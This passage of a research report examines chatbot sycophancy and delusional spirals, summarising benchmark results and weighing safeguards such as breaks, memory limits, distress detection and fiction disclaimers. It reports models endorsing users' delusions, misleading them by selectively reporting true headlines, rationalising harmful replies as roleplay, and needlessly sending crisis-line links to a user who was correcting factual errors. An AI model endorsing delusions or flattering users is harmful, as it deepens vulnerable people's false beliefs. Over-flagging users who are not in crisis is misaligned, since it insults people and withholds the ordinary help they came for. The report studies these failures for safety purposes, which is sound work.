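Later models generally do better than GPT-4o, though not on every measure. *DelusionEval* replayed passages from real delusional conversations and recorded each model's replies. Behaviours such as endorsing a delusion appeared in 50% of GPT-4o's replies, 16% of GPT-5.4's and 64% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed more relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic affinity, than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% against 14%).

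In the simulated conversations of *Lost in Delusion*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Four open models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41% to 61% of turns. *SimAI* (2026) simulated 42 vulnerable users and rated Claude Opus 4.5 safest, GPT-4o riskiest and Gemini 3 Pro in between. 404 Media reported a test of up to 116 turns that placed GPT-4o and Gemini among the riskiest models, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the safer ones. None of these tests covers the companies' newest models, and simulated users can't become deluded.

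For absorptive users, reducing praise may not be enough. In *Lost in Delusion*, the longer a chatbot accepted a delusional user's premises, the less likely it was to direct them to help (*r* = −.44). When users were distressed but not deluded, the correlation was positive (*r* = .26). A chatbot that stops flattering Helen but keeps building on the idea that her ghost is real might be little safer.

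### Why accurate answers and warnings fall short

A chatbot that never states a falsehood can still mislead. In one version of their model, Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot two true headlines per round. When it was sycophantic, it reported whichever better supported what the user had just said. Spirals were rarer than when the chatbot could invent claims, but more common than with an impartial chatbot.

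The model's settings show why. Each headline has a 2 in 5 chance of pointing to the false belief, so an impartial chatbot reports a misleading headline 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced the false belief, a fully sycophantic chatbot can report a misleading headline unless both headlines point to the truth:

*1 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 64%*

If a user has just voiced the truth, the chatbot reports a misleading headline only when both available headlines are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5). An undecided user voices each view equally often, so she gets misleading headlines 40% of the time, no more than from an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% confident in the false belief, she voices it so often that most of the replies support it. With ten headlines to choose from, the chance of a misleading headline after she voices the false belief would rise from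 64% to over 99%, and real chatbots have far more facts to choose from.

Warning users about sycophancy also reduces the risk, but doesn't eliminate it. In the model, a warned user works out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot is and discounts what it reports. She spirals much less often than an unwarned user, but when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, she still spirals more often than she would with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery becomes obvious and her risk falls. A warned user still faces some extra risk from a sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than invented facts.

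Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy, but their delusional spirals continued. The simulated user also never forgets the warning, whereas a real user engrossed in a conversation might, and a highly absorptive user might perhaps forget it more easily.

### Breaks, fresh conversations and memory

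OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, to limit how long people talk. These should help absorptive users if absorption does harm by making people lose track of time. But when someone returns to the same conversation after a break, all the chatbot's earlier replies are still there.

Starting a new conversation could do more. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's own earlier replies did the most to keep delusions going, and once this influence had built up, it tended to stay high for about 17 more chatbot messages. *DelusionEval* found that longer conversation histories make replies worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages increased how often chatbots failed to discourage self-harm, from 30% to 41%.

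A new conversation starts without the chatbot's earlier replies, but the user may begin it by stating the same belief. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. A chatbot that can recover would also help people who never start a new conversation.

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may carry a user's delusion into a new one. The evidence for limiting memory is indirect, because neither the audit nor *DelusionEval* tested memory across conversations. *Lost in Delusion* found that when the open models summarised the conversation before replying, their odds of directing the user to help fell by 39%. A stored summary might have a similar effect if it presents the delusion as background information.

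Limiting memory also has drawbacks. A novelist would have to describe her characters again in each conversation, and a chatbot without memory can't detect that someone has been awake and writing to it for three nights.

### Detecting distress and delusions

Carlbring and Andersson recommend that chatbots detect early signs of psychosis, help users stay grounded and encourage them to seek human help. *Lost in Delusion* reports that detecting distress is not enough. It compared conversations with similar levels of distress in which the user either was or was not deluded. When asked to assess the user in the most distressed turns, every model usually recognised the distress in both groups. But one open model, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to help in 37% of those turns when the user was not deluded and 8% when the user was.

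Telling the open models to assess distress before replying made them less likely to enable harm, but this benefit disappeared when the user was deluded. They endorsed fewer delusions when they checked for delusional beliefs, then wrote themselves advice on how to respond. However, the checks were unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly detected delusions in 62% of turns that contained only distress, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of turns that contained a delusion.

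False alarms can be insulting. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whom ChatGPT repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line while they were trying to correct its factual errors. Absorptive people might get more false alarms if they write more fiction or talk more about spirits. Mehta and colleagues warn that religious, figurative and fictional messages are especially easy to misclassify, and advise against using their own labels for automated enforcement.

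A chatbot can correctly recognize warning signs and still reply poorly. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe, but Haiku's replies were more dismissive of users' emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a 0–2 scale). Someone who feels dismissed may move to a more agreeable chatbot. Clinicians try to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the delusion, and Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that contradicting a delusion outright often doesn't work.

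Chatbots may also fail to notice when their advice isn't working. In the audit, one simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while apparently still typing to GPT-5. The chatbot responded positively and did not question the story.

### Declining to claim consciousness

In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, nearly half of the people with clear delusions believed that AI was conscious. A chatbot that doesn't claim to have feelings would at least not give them false evidence for that belief, though that may not be enough to persuade people that it has no mind.

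For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults in November 2024 to watch no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Ratings averaged 2.76 among those who watched the companion video, compared with 2.40 among everyone else. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, perhaps because ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale.

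In a second experiment with 604 people in August 2025, the companion video again raised the ratings. Participants also received factual questions along with answers from a fictitious chatbot. Overall, the videos made no clear difference to how often people accepted the chatbot's answers. But when an answer contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video accepted it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants.

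The experiments suggest that companies could do more good by not promoting chatbots as companions than by adding reminders that chatbots are machines. Noticing contradictions may not help much in a delusional spiral, because the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Neither experiment appears to have compared absorptive viewers with others.

A disclaimer that flatly denies the chatbot is conscious would overstate what experts know. The chatbot could more accurately explain that writing "I feel" doesn't show that it feels anything. Some users may still dismiss this as something the company forces the chatbot to write.

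### Separating fiction from fact

Chatbots themselves can blur the line between fiction and fact. In one conversation in the audit, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about vaccine tampering as a "thought experiment", then praised the result for reading like a real leak. In *DelusionEval*, Qwen3.5's private reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as roleplay or creative writing. But some of the users Mehta and colleagues studied apparently began with roleplay and came to believe it, so a chatbot shouldn't treat a conversation as fiction just because it started that way.

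A permanent banner stating that the story is fictional would be simple to add, but users might soon stop noticing it. Frequent interruptions would be harder to miss but would spoil the story for people who were never confused. It might be better to interrupt when the user asks about real life. If Helen asks the ghost whether she should leave her job, the chatbot could step out of the story, discuss the job with her as an ordinary assistant and then offer to continue. It would not need to interrupt when one of her characters leaves a job.

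Spiritual conversations need a different approach, because believers don't regard them as fiction. A chatbot can discuss prayer or the meaning of a dream without calling the user's faith a delusion. But it should not write as though it were God or a dead relative giving real instructions.

No study appears to have tested whether highly absorptive users notice a disclaimer in the middle of a story. They might be too engrossed to see it, treat it as part of the plot, or notice it and resent the interruption. Even if they remember the disclaimer afterwards, it has failed if they still act on advice from a character in the story.

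An experiment could randomly assign people with known absorption scores to a story with no disclaimer, one with a disclaimer banner, or one that is interrupted when they ask a character for real advice. Researchers would then measure what participants remembered, how much they trusted the advice and how much they enjoyed the story. If the banner worked for most people but not for the most absorbed readers, it would falsely reassure absorptive users.

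### Instructions written in advance

Some safeguards can come from the user or a clinician. In *Delusions by design?*, Hamilton Morrin's team proposes three:

- **Personalized instructions** tell the chatbot about a patient's warning signs and how to respond to them.
- **Reflective check-ins** regularly prompt the user to consider whether their ideas still fit reality.
- **Digital advance statements** record, while someone is well, what the chatbot should do if they become ill again.

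After her first episode, Ms. A could have asked ChatGPT not to discuss contacting her brother and to suggest calling her psychiatrist if she mentioned two nights without sleep. But she might have deleted these instructions once she became unwell, or used a different chatbot. A clinician could have asked her in advance whether someone she trusted should have to approve any changes. The chatbot would also need to remember the instructions, which a rule against all memory would prevent. And it would have to keep following them late in a long conversation, when replies tend to get worse.

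These measures mainly help people who already know they are vulnerable. Bergson and colleagues found that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in some patients. Most of these patients were in their first episode, so many would have had no reason to write an advance statement.

An absorptive user with no illness could still write simpler instructions, even without a questionnaire score. She might ask the chatbot to stop the story at midnight, or never to let a character advise her about money.

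### Protecting everyone or only absorptive users

Companies should make chatbots less sycophantic for everyone, even if sycophancy harms absorptive users more. In one version of the earlier invented table, sycophancy causes 40 extra delusions per 10,000 highly absorptive users and 10 per 10,000 others. If 100,000 of a million users are highly absorptive, giving everyone a less sycophantic chatbot would prevent 1,300 cases, 400 of them among the highly absorptive. Giving it only to highly absorptive users would prevent just those 400, even if the company identified every such user.

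The main argument for targeting is that some safeguards make chatbots worse for people who don't need them. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold and lacked the rapport they had built with GPT-4o. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a new version would have a personality closer to GPT-4o's for people who wanted it.

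When users can choose how their chatbot responds, the people who choose the warmest, most elaborate chatbot may include many of those it could harm. Companies could reduce this risk by letting users choose the tone and style of replies but not whether the chatbot endorses false beliefs. For example, a chatbot set to be playful could still tell a user that their proof is wrong.

Interruptions, memory limits and referrals to help are a greater burden on users, so chatbots should base them on what is happening in the conversation or what the user has asked for, not on an absorption score.
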